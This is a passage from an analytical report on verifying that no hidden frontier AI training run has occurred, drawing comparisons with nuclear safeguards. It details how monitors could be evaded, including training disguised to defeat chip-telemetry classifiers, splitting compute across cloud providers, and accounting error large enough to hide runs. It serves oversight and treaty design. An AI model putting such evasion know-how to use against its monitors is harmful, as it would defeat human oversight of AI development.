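- **Sound:** The transformers would hum at a steady 100 or 120 hertz. A floating microphone would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers to hear it, usually inside the country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms make the same tone, so identifying the source would probably take sonar.
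- **Sight:** Neither cameras nor radar on satellites can see a pod 30 meters down.

The 45-megawatt cluster needed for 10^26 operations would be about a quarter as large and produce about a quarter of the heat. By the study's formulas, its hum would carry less than half as far.

An undersea cluster would be easier to detect during construction. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables a large cluster needs. Satellites can track those ships and monitor the few shipyards able to build the pods. A cluster finished before a treaty took effect would escape this kind of surveillance, although repair ships might still reveal it. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings much more likely choices, mainly because technicians can walk into them.

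### A hundred innocent buildings

Any search sensitive enough to detect a disguised data center will also flag other buildings. If analysts screen 5,000 large buildings and wrongly flag 2 percent of those that aren't hidden data centers, they will get about 100 false alarms. Suppose they initially estimate a 10 percent chance that one hidden site exists, and their search has an 80 percent chance of flagging it if it does. They should then expect only about one in 1,250 flagged buildings to be a hidden data center.

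Real false-alarm rates are poorly known. Parshall proposes flagging commercial buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts and use power almost evenly around the clock. Of 796 buildings with published meter data, 6 met both criteria. In a computer model of the whole US building stock, only about 7 or 8 of 492,000 did. Nationwide, the first rate gives about 3,700 buildings to check and the second gives 8. The metered buildings were a convenience sample, and the model may make power use look more regular than it is. Neither figure includes factories, many of which run all night.

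A second screening could shorten the list. Suppose satellite images and electricity records each catch 80 percent of hidden sites and wrongly flag 2 percent of innocent ones, with independent errors. If inspectors visit only buildings flagged by both, they will check 2 innocent sites instead of the 100 flagged by either source alone, but they will catch only 64 percent of hidden sites. Visiting every building flagged by at least one source would catch 96 percent but require checking 198 innocent sites. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two sources as independent, which seems optimistic. A steel mill has both a large electrical load and a lot of cooling equipment, so a data center hidden inside one could escape both searches.

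The veterinary assumption of perfect specificity depends on following up every alarm. A government can prevent this by refusing to open a building, and its reason may have nothing to do with a hidden data center. It may be protecting a weapons program, for example. Suppose a government would turn inspectors away from 1 percent of innocent sites and from any hidden data center. With 100 innocent sites on the list, there is a 63 percent chance that a government with no hidden data center would refuse at least one visit. If the screening is sure to flag any hidden site, a refusal then raises the probability that the government is hiding one from 10 percent to only about 15 percent. With 10 innocent sites on the list, a refusal would raise it to 54 percent. Resolving as many alarms as possible remotely therefore makes any later refusal much stronger evidence of a hidden data center.

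Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself and presume that it conceals a substantive one, as nuclear inspectors have done. This would discourage refusal, but the verifier still wouldn't know what is in the building. The formula for an empty search applies only if investigators have cleared every alarm. If they have cleared 95 of 100 and the government has blocked the other five, a certificate that treats those five as cleared would overstate the probability that no undeclared run took place.

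### Putting numbers on the chain

The table gives assumed values for a 45-megawatt site in two situations. In one, a company runs an ordinary-looking data center in a country whose regulator can read utility records. In the other, a government disguises the site, and outsiders can monitor it only by satellite and through whatever inspections they can negotiate.

| Step | Company, undisguised site | Government, disguised site | Basis for the values |
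|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 95% | 95% | Judgment: satellites can photograph almost any land, but someone has to order and examine the images |
| Visible sign | 95% | 50% | Load and cooling needs for the company; judgment for the government |
| Recognition | 80% | 40% | One small classifier test for the company; judgment for the government |
| Follow-up | 95% | 80% | Judgment about powers of entry and refusals |
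| Sensitivity | 69% | 15% | Product of the four |

Photographing every hectare would raise the government figure only from 15 to 16 percent. Doubling the chance that analysts recognize a site in the images would raise the figure to 30 percent. A regime could measure that chance for undisguised sites by giving analysts images of a region without telling them where its data centers are. For disguised sites, cooperating governments would need to hide some facilities of their own and have a separate team look for them.

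## What can monitoring inside declared data centers show?

Chip registries and satellite images can't reveal a training run hidden inside a declared data center. To rule one out, the verifier needs the operator to account for what every chip was doing, and needs a way to detect a false account. Researchers have proposed having the chips sign statements about their work, recognizing training from chip readings, recording the site's traffic and re-running samples of it, and auditing the company's chip-hours. These methods differ mainly in what the verifier has to trust.

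### Statements signed by chips

An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about what the chip is or has been running. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the chip signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. If every chip in a data center signed a continuous record of its work, a verifier could add up the records and look for undeclared training.

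Companies already use attestation for narrower jobs. In a 2026 pilot, the auditing group AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions Google was not allowed to see. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), hardware attestation let both sides approve the code before the encrypted questions and the model entered a protected part of Google's hardware. This established what one protected system was running during one test, but not what the rest of Google's chips were doing.

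Recording the work of a whole site would require firmware that monitors what each chip does and signs the result. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) says that such firmware does not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an auditing framework whose designers call its highest level of assurance, which includes hardware attestation, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible." *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites a more optimistic estimate that the technology exists and would take two to four years to build into AI chips and servers.

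The verifier would have to trust the chip's design, the factory, the firmware and the secrecy of the keys, which rival governments are unlikely to do. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, Cankaya doubts that they would rely on commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' home governments. The paper's design treats every chip as untrustworthy, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it made it domestically.

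Attestation also covers only the chips that sign records. Suppose 10,000 of the chips at a 100,000-chip site are too old to do so. Those chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 290 days while the other 90,000 signed truthful records. Chips missing from the registry would sign nothing either.

A failure can also affect every chip at once. An attacker who extracts one chip's key can falsify only that chip's record, but if an attacker breaks the signing scheme itself, or steals the key with which the manufacturer vouches for all its chips, every statement made with that scheme becomes worthless. That includes statements from earlier years if nobody knows when the break happened. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that someone has secretly broken a scheme used at two sites. The chance that both records are open to forgery is then also 5 percent, not the 0.25 percent obtained by treating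 the sites as independent, and adding a hundred more sites that use the same scheme would not lower it.

### Recognizing training from chip readings

Training and inference put different loads on a chip. After a model processes a batch of text, training also calculates how to correct the parameters, which takes about twice as much computation as processing the text. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether software could recognize training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. The software took the readings once a second and had no access to the model or its data.

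Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 data center chip. In five rounds, they designed training workloads to look like something else, retrained the classifier to recognize them, and then tried to defeat the new version. This produced 20 families of evasive workloads. Across all runs, the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It recognized 98.9 percent of training samples and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the others.

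The 98.2 percent figure includes evasive workloads from families the classifier had been trained on. For a harder test, Rahman and Tajdari left one family at a time out of training and measured how often the classifier still caught workloads from that family.

| Families left out of the classifier's training | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 18 families designed without access to the classifier's inner workings, average | 95.2% |
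| The hardest of those 18 | 59.1% |
| The four families that used several chips together | 99.6% to 100% |
| Two families designed with access to the classifier's inner workings | 87.4% and 42.6% |
| All 20 families, average | 92.2% |

The abstract gives detection rates of 43 to 87 percent for the most challenging unexpected workloads. These are the two averages for the workload families whose designers could study the classifier, and the lower one comes from only three variants. After Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on those families, it detected all of them. A verifier can therefore expect to catch a disguise it has seen before, but may miss a new one more than half the time.

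These tests used at most eight chips at once, in a single machine. The results for several chips are encouraging, because chips that train a model together exchange data in a pattern that is hard to hide. But a disguise that works on one chip probably works on the others too, so a run on 32,000 chips doesn't give monitors 32,000 independent chances to detect it.

False alarms would also multiply at full scale. A site with 100,000 chips serving customers would produce 288 million half-minute samples a day, and a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent would produce 8.8 million false alarms daily. A practical monitor would have to respond only to patterns that persist over many hours or many chips. Rahman and Tajdari did not test such a monitor on a cluster of this size.

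All these results assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say that a working system would need a tamper-resistant way of reading the chip, a signed channel to the verifier, and protected monitoring software. Classification therefore depends on much of the same missing hardware as attestation when used against the owner of a data center. It is closer to being usable against a cloud customer, because the customer controls only the software on the rented chips and the cloud company controls the machine.

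Measuring a chip from the outside avoids having to trust the chip's own readings. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current during permitted work. A program then flagged any current that looked different from these recordings. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of training samples, including training disguised in five ways that were new to the program. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training mixed into permitted work, half of them within three seconds.

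The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, although one alarm is very little evidence for a rate. The verifier must also trust the original recording of permitted work. When Kimpson contaminated that recording with training, the monitor could fail to raise any alarm during hidden training. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor on known training, but this does not expose every kind of contamination. The experiment used one chip and a small model, and did not include an operator who adapted to the monitor.

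### Work split among cloud providers

A customer can rent chips from several cloud companies, each of which has records of only part of the run. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large payment into smaller ones to stay below a bank's reporting limit. They argue that detecting it is probably feasible under five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten companies can host frontier training.
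- They record basic measurements of each job.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a regulator.
- The developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

Each company would check every job and count it as possible training if its total operations, its operations per second, or the speed of the connections between its machines exceeded a threshold. The next step is to combine all of a customer's possible training jobs, including those that ran one after another or ran at the same time and exchanged data. If the combined operations or speed exceeded a limit, inspectors would take a closer look. For a reporting limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest counting single jobs of 10^24 operations or more.

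The main argument for the thresholds is that a developer can disguise training only by adding irrelevant work, which doesn't reduce the operations or connection speed that the training needs. The thresholds should therefore be harder to evade than a classifier that looks for patterns.

This method would raise many false alarms. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that a frontier run below it would take at least three years. For a run of 10^26 operations, that limit is equivalent to about 2,600 H100s at 40 percent of their top speed. The 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 were enough for more than 5,000 customers with 2,600 each. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because few companies can afford frontier training, but many more can afford 2,600 chips.

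Their argument rests on logic, and they did not test it on real cloud records. They concede that it would fail if developers could train parts of a model separately with almost no exchange of data. They considered this unlikely to work at the frontier, partly because the experiments they cite used only four servers with eight chips each. Covenant-72B, the dispersed run of 4.8 × 10^23 operations, has since far exceeded that scale, though it is still far below 10^26 operations.

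The scheme also depends on recognizing when different accounts belong to the same developer. Cloud companies already collect most of the measurements, but the reporting is only partly in place. To cover customers who rent in several countries, American, European and Chinese companies would have to report to a common body.

### Recording traffic and re-running samples

Cankaya proposes recording all the data that passes through a data center's cables and checking a small part of it later. Devices called network taps copy the data and calculate a hash of each piece, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator keeps the data, and the verifier receives only the hashes. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a sealed facility. Computers there repeat the declared work and check that it gives the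 recorded output. Only the result of the check leaves the facility.

The operator can't invent a record afterward, because it would not match the hash, and can't know in advance which records the verifier will choose. The system doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a detailed design for the taps, using passive optical splitters so that the operator can see everything the verifier receives. Both sides do have to trust the physical security of the site. Guards, cameras and inspections must ensure that every cable to the outside passes through a tap and that nobody installs a secret transmitter.

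Cankaya and colleagues aim to use taps at a data center's boundary to stop the results of hidden work from leaving unnoticed. The taps do not directly prevent the work itself, so a developer might complete a secret run and then be unable to get the model out. Recording the training would take additional taps on the connections between chips. The design also focuses on data centers that serve customers, and it doesn't remove messages hidden in the text that customers send.

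The formula for checking listed chips applies here too, with f as the share of the recorded work that is false and d as the chance that re-running exposes a false record:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f × d).

The table assumes that re-running always exposes a false record, so d is 1.

| Share of recorded work that is false | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 36 | 56 |
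| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The verifier should measure this share in chip-hours and choose each check by picking a chip and an hour at random. A training run might be a single entry in a log with millions of customer requests, so a random choice of entries would almost never include it. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10^26 operations takes up 8 percent of a year's work, and 36 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching it. Among 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, the same run would take up 0.053 percent, and about 5,650 checks would give the same chance. If re-running exposed only half of the false records, the verifier would need about 11,300 checks worldwide.

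Sampling therefore takes little work, but interpreting a mismatch may take more. An honest record can fail to match because repeating an AI computation does not always give exactly the same output, and because hardware sometimes makes errors. If one honest record in 1,000 failed to match, the 5,650 checks would produce about six innocent mismatches and three caused by the hidden run. Cankaya argues that the parties need to agree beforehand on an investigation procedure that always ends in a finding of either error or malice.

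The technology is at the design and pilot stage. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system for re-running computations, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The LessWrong user David (in Somerville) wrote on December 1, 2026, in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, that verification tools were not ready to deploy. David disclaims any expertise, but nothing in the engineers' own accounts contradicts that assessment.

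### Accounting for every chip-hour

Re-running samples can only test the records that exist, so someone also has to check that the records and idle time account for every available chip-hour. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every limit on AI development requires such a check, because a developer could otherwise use chips that nobody effectively monitors to break the limit.

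*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 17, 2026) proposes a way to account for an AI company's computing power. The company would log every job with its chip-hours, user, and the model or code involved. It would convert different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose and estimate idle time. It might then publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it says do not advance AI capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the results. In one illustrative disclosure, 64 percent of the computing power goes to research that improves capabilities, 19 percent goes to serving customers, 7 percent is idle, and the rest goes to safeguards and other research.

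Dean and Larsen want to slow AI development by limiting the share that goes to capabilities research, so they did not design their proposed audit to find a single hidden run. They consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, but they estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. When they announced the proposal, they wrote that they were not very confident in any given detail.

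At a company with a million H100-equivalents, a 6 percent error amounts to 60,000 chips. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations takes 32,000, so an error of that size could conceal nearly two such runs at once, or about seven in a year. The auditor would need an error below 3.2 percent to rule out even one 90-day run, and below 0.8 percent to rule out a run spread over a year. At a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a 6 percent error amounts to 2.2 million chip-days a year, about three-quarters of what the run needs. The same audit could therefore support a certificate at 10^26 operations for the smaller company but not for the larger one.

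Although most of a 6 percent error might come from harmless mistakes in sorting jobs, an auditor who can't tell which hours are wrong has to assume they could all belong to one run. The published categories would not rule out an undeclared run either, because a company could honestly report its total for capabilities research and still fail to declare one of the runs within it. A certificate would need accounts that add up the compute used by all the jobs contributing to each model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that unclear rules for this kind of counting create loopholes, and they propose seven principles for closing them.

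The audit relies on the company's logs, the auditor's independence and the threat of punishment for false reports. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives might lie, or that employees might conspire without the executives' knowledge. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then moving the disclosures to documents with more serious legal consequences, such as financial reports. Those consequences would do little to deter a company hiding a training run on its own government's orders. A United Nations (2025) brief listed the amount and allocation of computing power among the things that could be verified "today or in the near future," but a statistical certificate would also require an estimate of how accurately they can be verified.

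### Checking the accounts with a power meter

A power meter offers a check on the accounts that does not depend on the company's logs. It works well for idle chips, which draw much less power than chips that are training. Checking how much work the busy chips have done is harder, because the energy cost of an operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues derive a limit on the hidden work that a perfectly accurate meter could miss:

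hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + slack] ÷ r_hidden.

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy use per declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest energy use per hidden operation, and slack is the uncertainty about energy used for anything else. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that in the worst case a company could hide work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because they measure capacity in the declared number format, and hidden work could use a faster one. A schedule they constructed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41 percent. If the verifier can also re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions, and other restrictions apply, the worst case falls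 to 5.9 percent. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that could still amount to 1.9 × 10^26 hidden operations a year, assuming the A100 result also holds for H100s. Power readings can therefore help expose chips that a company falsely reports as idle, but they can't replace checks on the work itself.

### An illustrative sensitivity

Suppose a regime combined full accounts with recorded traffic and random re-runs. Its sensitivity to a hidden run at a declared site would be the product of three probabilities: that the run would have to use chips covered by the records, that nobody had compromised the recording system, and that the samples would expose the run. For a private company, assumed values of 95, 90 and 95 percent give a sensitivity of 81 percent. For a government that controls the site and its guards, values of 80, 40 and 95 percent give 30 percent. The 95 percent for sampling follows from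 the arithmetic above if re-running is reliable, but the other values are guesses. Nobody can deploy such a system yet, so neither figure could support a certificate issued in December 2026.

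## What have nuclear inspectors learned about proving that nothing is hidden?

Nuclear inspectors have faced governments that were hiding weapons programs, so there is a record of what they missed and what eventually exposed it. No AI monitoring system has yet faced a government determined to hide a training run. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out checks known as safeguards in about 190 countries. It sets numerical goals for detecting the removal of declared nuclear material, but gives no number when it concludes that a country has no undeclared material.

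### Numerical goals for declared material

The goals are based on the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material someone would need to make a nuclear bomb. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A significant quantity is the equivalent of a design run, but it has stayed the same for decades, while a design run has to shrink as training methods improve.

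Inspectors also have to detect a diversion in time for governments to respond. The IAEA therefore estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. The table compares these estimates with the agency's detection goals (IAEA, 2014).

| Material | Time to make bomb components | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
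| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A state with plutonium metal could finish the weapon components before a monthly inspection found anything missing, although the estimates assume that it has already built and tested everything else it needs. A trained AI model needs no conversion, and its owner can copy it as soon as training ends. Daley argues that a regime that detects the run only after training ends provides information but no warning. For a 90-day run, monthly checks that never missed a run would leave at least 60 days to respond before training ended.

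The IAEA also sets a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. Suppose a store holds 100 identical canisters, each containing a kilogram of plutonium, and its operator replaces eight with fakes. Inspectors choosing canisters at random must test 3 for a 20 percent chance of finding a fake, 9 for a 50 percent chance and 25 for a 90 percent chance. If their test detects only half of the fakes it is used on, 25 checks give a 66 percent chance. According to the glossary, the probability that inspectors achieve can differ in this way from the one they planned for.

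For countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements, the agency also maps the technically plausible paths to a bomb, much as a verifier of AI training would list the routes to an undeclared run. For example, a state might take used fuel from a declared reactor, secretly process it at a declared plant and convert the product to metal at an undeclared site. The agency then plans activities to detect each step. It deliberately leaves the state's intentions out of this analysis.

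### The broader conclusion

In 1997, after discoveries in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If a country has both this protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all of the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

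The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* lists the steps. The agency must carry out enough inspections and other checks, evaluate everything it knows about the country, and deal with any anomalies. It can then draw the conclusion if it has found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity that "in its judgement" would raise a concern.

The agency does not automatically draw the conclusion when it finds nothing. For 2023, the IAEA (2024) drew it for 74 of the 136 countries with both agreements. It had found no sign of diversion in the other 62, but was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. For 2025, the agency drew the conclusion for 75 countries and was still evaluating 63, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Countries can also lose the conclusion. Ukraine again did not receive it in 2025 because the war kept inspectors from some declared material,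 although they saw no sign of a weapons program. An AI regime would also need to be able to withhold a certificate without accusing anyone.

The IAEA says that it cannot provide absolute assurance and aims for "credible" assurance instead, but it gives no probability for the broader conclusion. A probability would be hard to produce because inspectors have no list of undeclared sites to sample from, so they cannot calculate their chance of detecting one. The agency would also need a prior, which would require it to state how likely each member country was to cheat, and its path analysis excludes judgments about intent. Leaving out the number avoids a dispute over those estimates, but readers cannot tell whether the evidence for a given country supports 80 percent confidence or 99 percent.

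Outsiders can see only how much work the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does. In 2025, it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained almost 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Inspectors need access to meet even their numerical goals. The IAEA (2026) reported in June that it had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. If all of it is enriched to 60 percent, it amounts to more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had measured this material before they lost access. For 2025, the agency drew no conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

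### How hidden programs came to light

The table gives approximate dates for well-known cases. The end date is when the public learned of the program, though foreign intelligence services often knew or suspected something earlier.

| Program | Began | Became public | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Defeat in war, a defector, satellite images and inspectors |
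| South Africa's bombs | 1979 | 1993 | 14 | The president's announcement |
| Iran's enrichment research | 1985 | 2003 | 18 | Inspections that followed the exposure of Natanz |
| Iran's Natanz plant | 2000 | 2002 | 2 | An exiled opposition group |
| Syria's reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs obtained by Israeli intelligence |
| Iran's Fordow plant | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence |

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked in secret in other buildings at the same complex. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, write that the safeguards system largely missed the program. After the Gulf War, a defector's information and satellite images led inspectors to a convoy carrying enrichment equipment, which they photographed despite warning shots from Iraqi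 soldiers. Inspectors had unusually free access for the next four years, but Iraq withheld important documents until after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Other governments had been suspicious since 1977, when a Soviet satellite spotted its test site in the Kalahari. After President F. W. de Klerk confirmed the program in March 1993, inspectors had to establish that nothing remained. They used years of operating records to estimate how much enriched uranium the country could have made, and found that the declared stock was consistent with that estimate. The inspections worked largely because the government wanted them to succeed and let inspectors see what they asked for.

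**Iran.** In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed the nuclear site at Natanz. Inspectors first visited in February 2003, and swabs taken there and at a workshop in Tehran picked up particles of enriched uranium that Iran's account could not explain. By the end of the year, Iran had admitted to enrichment work going back to 1985. In September 2009, Iran told the IAEA about Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near Qom, four days before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew of it. The plant was not yet enriching uranium.

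Analysts had seen the building in Syria in satellite images, but its outer walls hid the shape of the reactor. Photographs taken inside revealed the reactor in 2007, and Israel bombed the building that September. Inspectors who arrived the following June found uranium particles. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

In none of these cases did a routine inspection of declared material provide the initial lead. Inspectors were much better at confirming a suspicion and measuring the extent of the undeclared work. The main counterexample is North Korea, where samples from declared facilities showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. A sample of declared material can therefore reveal undeclared work if the two have been in contact.

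These durations are long compared with a training run. If a hidden project faces a steady chance of exposure and takes six years on average to be exposed, the chance of exposure during a 90-day run is only 4 percent. Including a year to build the site raises the chance to 19 percent. The six-year average is an assumption loosely based on these cases, but even a three-year average gives only 34 percent for construction and the run combined. A certificate that relied on secrets coming out at the historical pace would usually be issued before a hidden run was exposed.

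### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors later faced the opposite problem in Iraq. They returned in November 2002, and by early March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the agency had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. An American-led search of the country then concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had not made a concerted effort to restart it.

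The formula for an empty search shows how governments could disagree about the same inspections. If the inspections had an 80 percent chance of finding a revived program and found nothing, a government that began with a 50 percent prior should have lowered it to 17 percent, while one that began at 90 percent should have lowered it only to 64 percent. If the second government also believed that Iraq could defeat any inspection, it put the chance of detection at zero, and no number of clean results could have lowered its estimate.

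Iraq's successful deception before 1991 gave governments a reason to start with a high prior probability that it was hiding weapons. But some of the evidence that kept suspicion high in 2002 was false, including forged documents about uranium purchases in Niger. An Iraqi informant known as Curveball also invented an account of mobile biological weapons laboratories, which American officials relied on in public. He admitted the lie in 2011. In the disease surveillance model, investigators resolve every false positive before they calculate anything, but the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 began before inspectors had finished their work.

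In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter essay written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) urges people working on AI verification to avoid worst-case thinking. They worry that the more damage a technology could do, the harder governments find it to set aside the worst possibilities, and that uncertainty about a rival can then encourage costly responses. But a verifier still has to assume a competent evader when estimating sensitivity, because assuming an incompetent one would make the search look better than it is. Whether such an evader exists is a separate judgment that belongs in the prior, and a government that assumes the worst there too will never accept a certificate.

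Panda and McKeon also object that people writing about AI mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear programs within a state remain civilian. In arms control, states agree on limits with each other and then judge whether the other side's behavior is consistent with them. This second kind of verification can involve very intrusive inspections, as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or rely entirely on remote sensors, as in the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban.

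A regulator checking companies for secret training runs would resemble the IAEA. An agreement between the United States and China would be arms control, even if an international secretariat collected the data. Each government would combine the secretariat's findings with its own intelligence and prior, so a single published probability could not replace either government's judgment. Panda and McKeon add that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has.

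### The programs missing from the record

The table lists only hidden programs that someone eventually found. It could look the same whether six programs had existed or sixty. It therefore gives no direct evidence of the share of programs that stay hidden, and it makes the usual time to discovery look too short.

Suppose that hidden programs take 20 years on average to be exposed, and that the chance of exposure is the same every year. Of the programs that began 20 years ago, 63 percent would have been exposed, after an average of 8.4 years, and 37 percent would still be secret. A researcher who knew only about the exposed programs would estimate an average of 8.4 years and could not tell from those cases that more than a third were missing.

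There is reason to think that few large nuclear weapons programs remain undiscovered. States that build bombs often test them, governments fall and their archives open, and officials retire and write memoirs. But small violations can go undetected. In 2004, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier, which safeguards had not caught. A secretly trained AI model may also be less likely than a bomb to be discovered later, because its owner can use it without any visible test.

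The old record may also be a poor guide to current methods. Allison and Herzog point out that detection has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis, while the tools for concealment improve more steadily. In their model, detection starts with a score of 50 and concealment with 20. They chose those scores to represent a common view that detectors are ahead, so the model shows how the lead could disappear but doesn't measure its size.

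### Where chips differ from nuclear material

Nuclear work leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cotton swab years later, but a chip that has finished a secret training run looks the same as one that has served customers. Logs may remain, but an operator can delete or falsify them. AI verification therefore depends more on observing the run as it happens, or on records that the operator could not alter afterward.

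Chips also have many more innocent uses. Daley cites a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos, which are easy to recognize and separate from civilian life, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. Daley places large computing clusters in between, since they are big industrial installations but one cluster can serve companies, researchers and the military.

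Hidden chips can also be reused, unlike plutonium that has been built into a bomb. A missed stockpile of 32,000 chips could therefore complete one 90-day training run after another. The nuclear parallel holds better for choosing what to monitor. Weapons can be assembled in a small laboratory, so nuclear monitoring has concentrated on producing the material, which needs large, visible plants. Large-scale training is the corresponding stage for AI, as long as frontier models still need it.

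### Informants and intelligence

Insiders, exiles and stolen photographs did much to expose the nuclear programs in Iraq, Iran and Syria. A single CIA informant, Chang Hsien-yi, was enough to expose Taiwan's weapons program. He was the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, and after he defected in 1988 the United States made Taiwan close the program. Informants like him would be a useful part of an AI verification regime, but its designers would first need to know how many people could expose a training run.

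Meta credited more than 500 people for its Llama 3 models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek credited about 200 for DeepSeek-V3. These lists include people who worked on other parts of the projects, and a secret team repeating known methods could be smaller. But the lists also leave out many of the people who bought the chips, built the data centers and kept the power on, some of whom might know about a secret site without knowing its purpose. Allison and Herzog expect AI to replace some of the experts a secret nuclear program needs. If AI also replaced some of the experts needed for a secret training run, fewer people would be able to expose it.

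The table applies the earlier calculation for dispersed sites to people, each of whom independently reveals the run with probability r. All values of r are assumptions.

| People who know | r = 1 in 10,000 | r = 1 in 1,000 | r = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 200 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 500 | 5% | 39% | 99% |

Nobody knows which column applies. Iraq offers a rough check on how well a repressive state can keep a secret. If an average of 3,000 people worked on its nuclear program for nine years and none of them exposed it, each person's chance of exposing it in a given year was probably below one in 9,000. At that rate, 500 people working for a year would have about a 5 percent chance of exposing a training run. Iraq is a pessimistic example because it is famous for having kept its secret.

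People on one project also share an employer, security rules and a fear of punishment, so their decisions about whether to talk are not independent. If half of all secret projects are so tightly controlled that nobody ever talks, informants can reveal at most the other half, however many people are involved.

Legal protection could raise r, but existing laws protect only some of the people who might report a hidden run. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act. The act does not require developers to declare training runs, so hiding one is not in itself a violation. Under EU law, someone who reports a company for failing to notify the European Commission of a large model has a clearer claim to protection. Neither law would help an employee of a secret government project who informed a rival country or a treaty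 secretariat. In the United States or China, that person could go to prison for revealing state secrets. A treaty could oblige both governments to protect people who report violations to its secretariat, but employees would have to trust their own government to comply.

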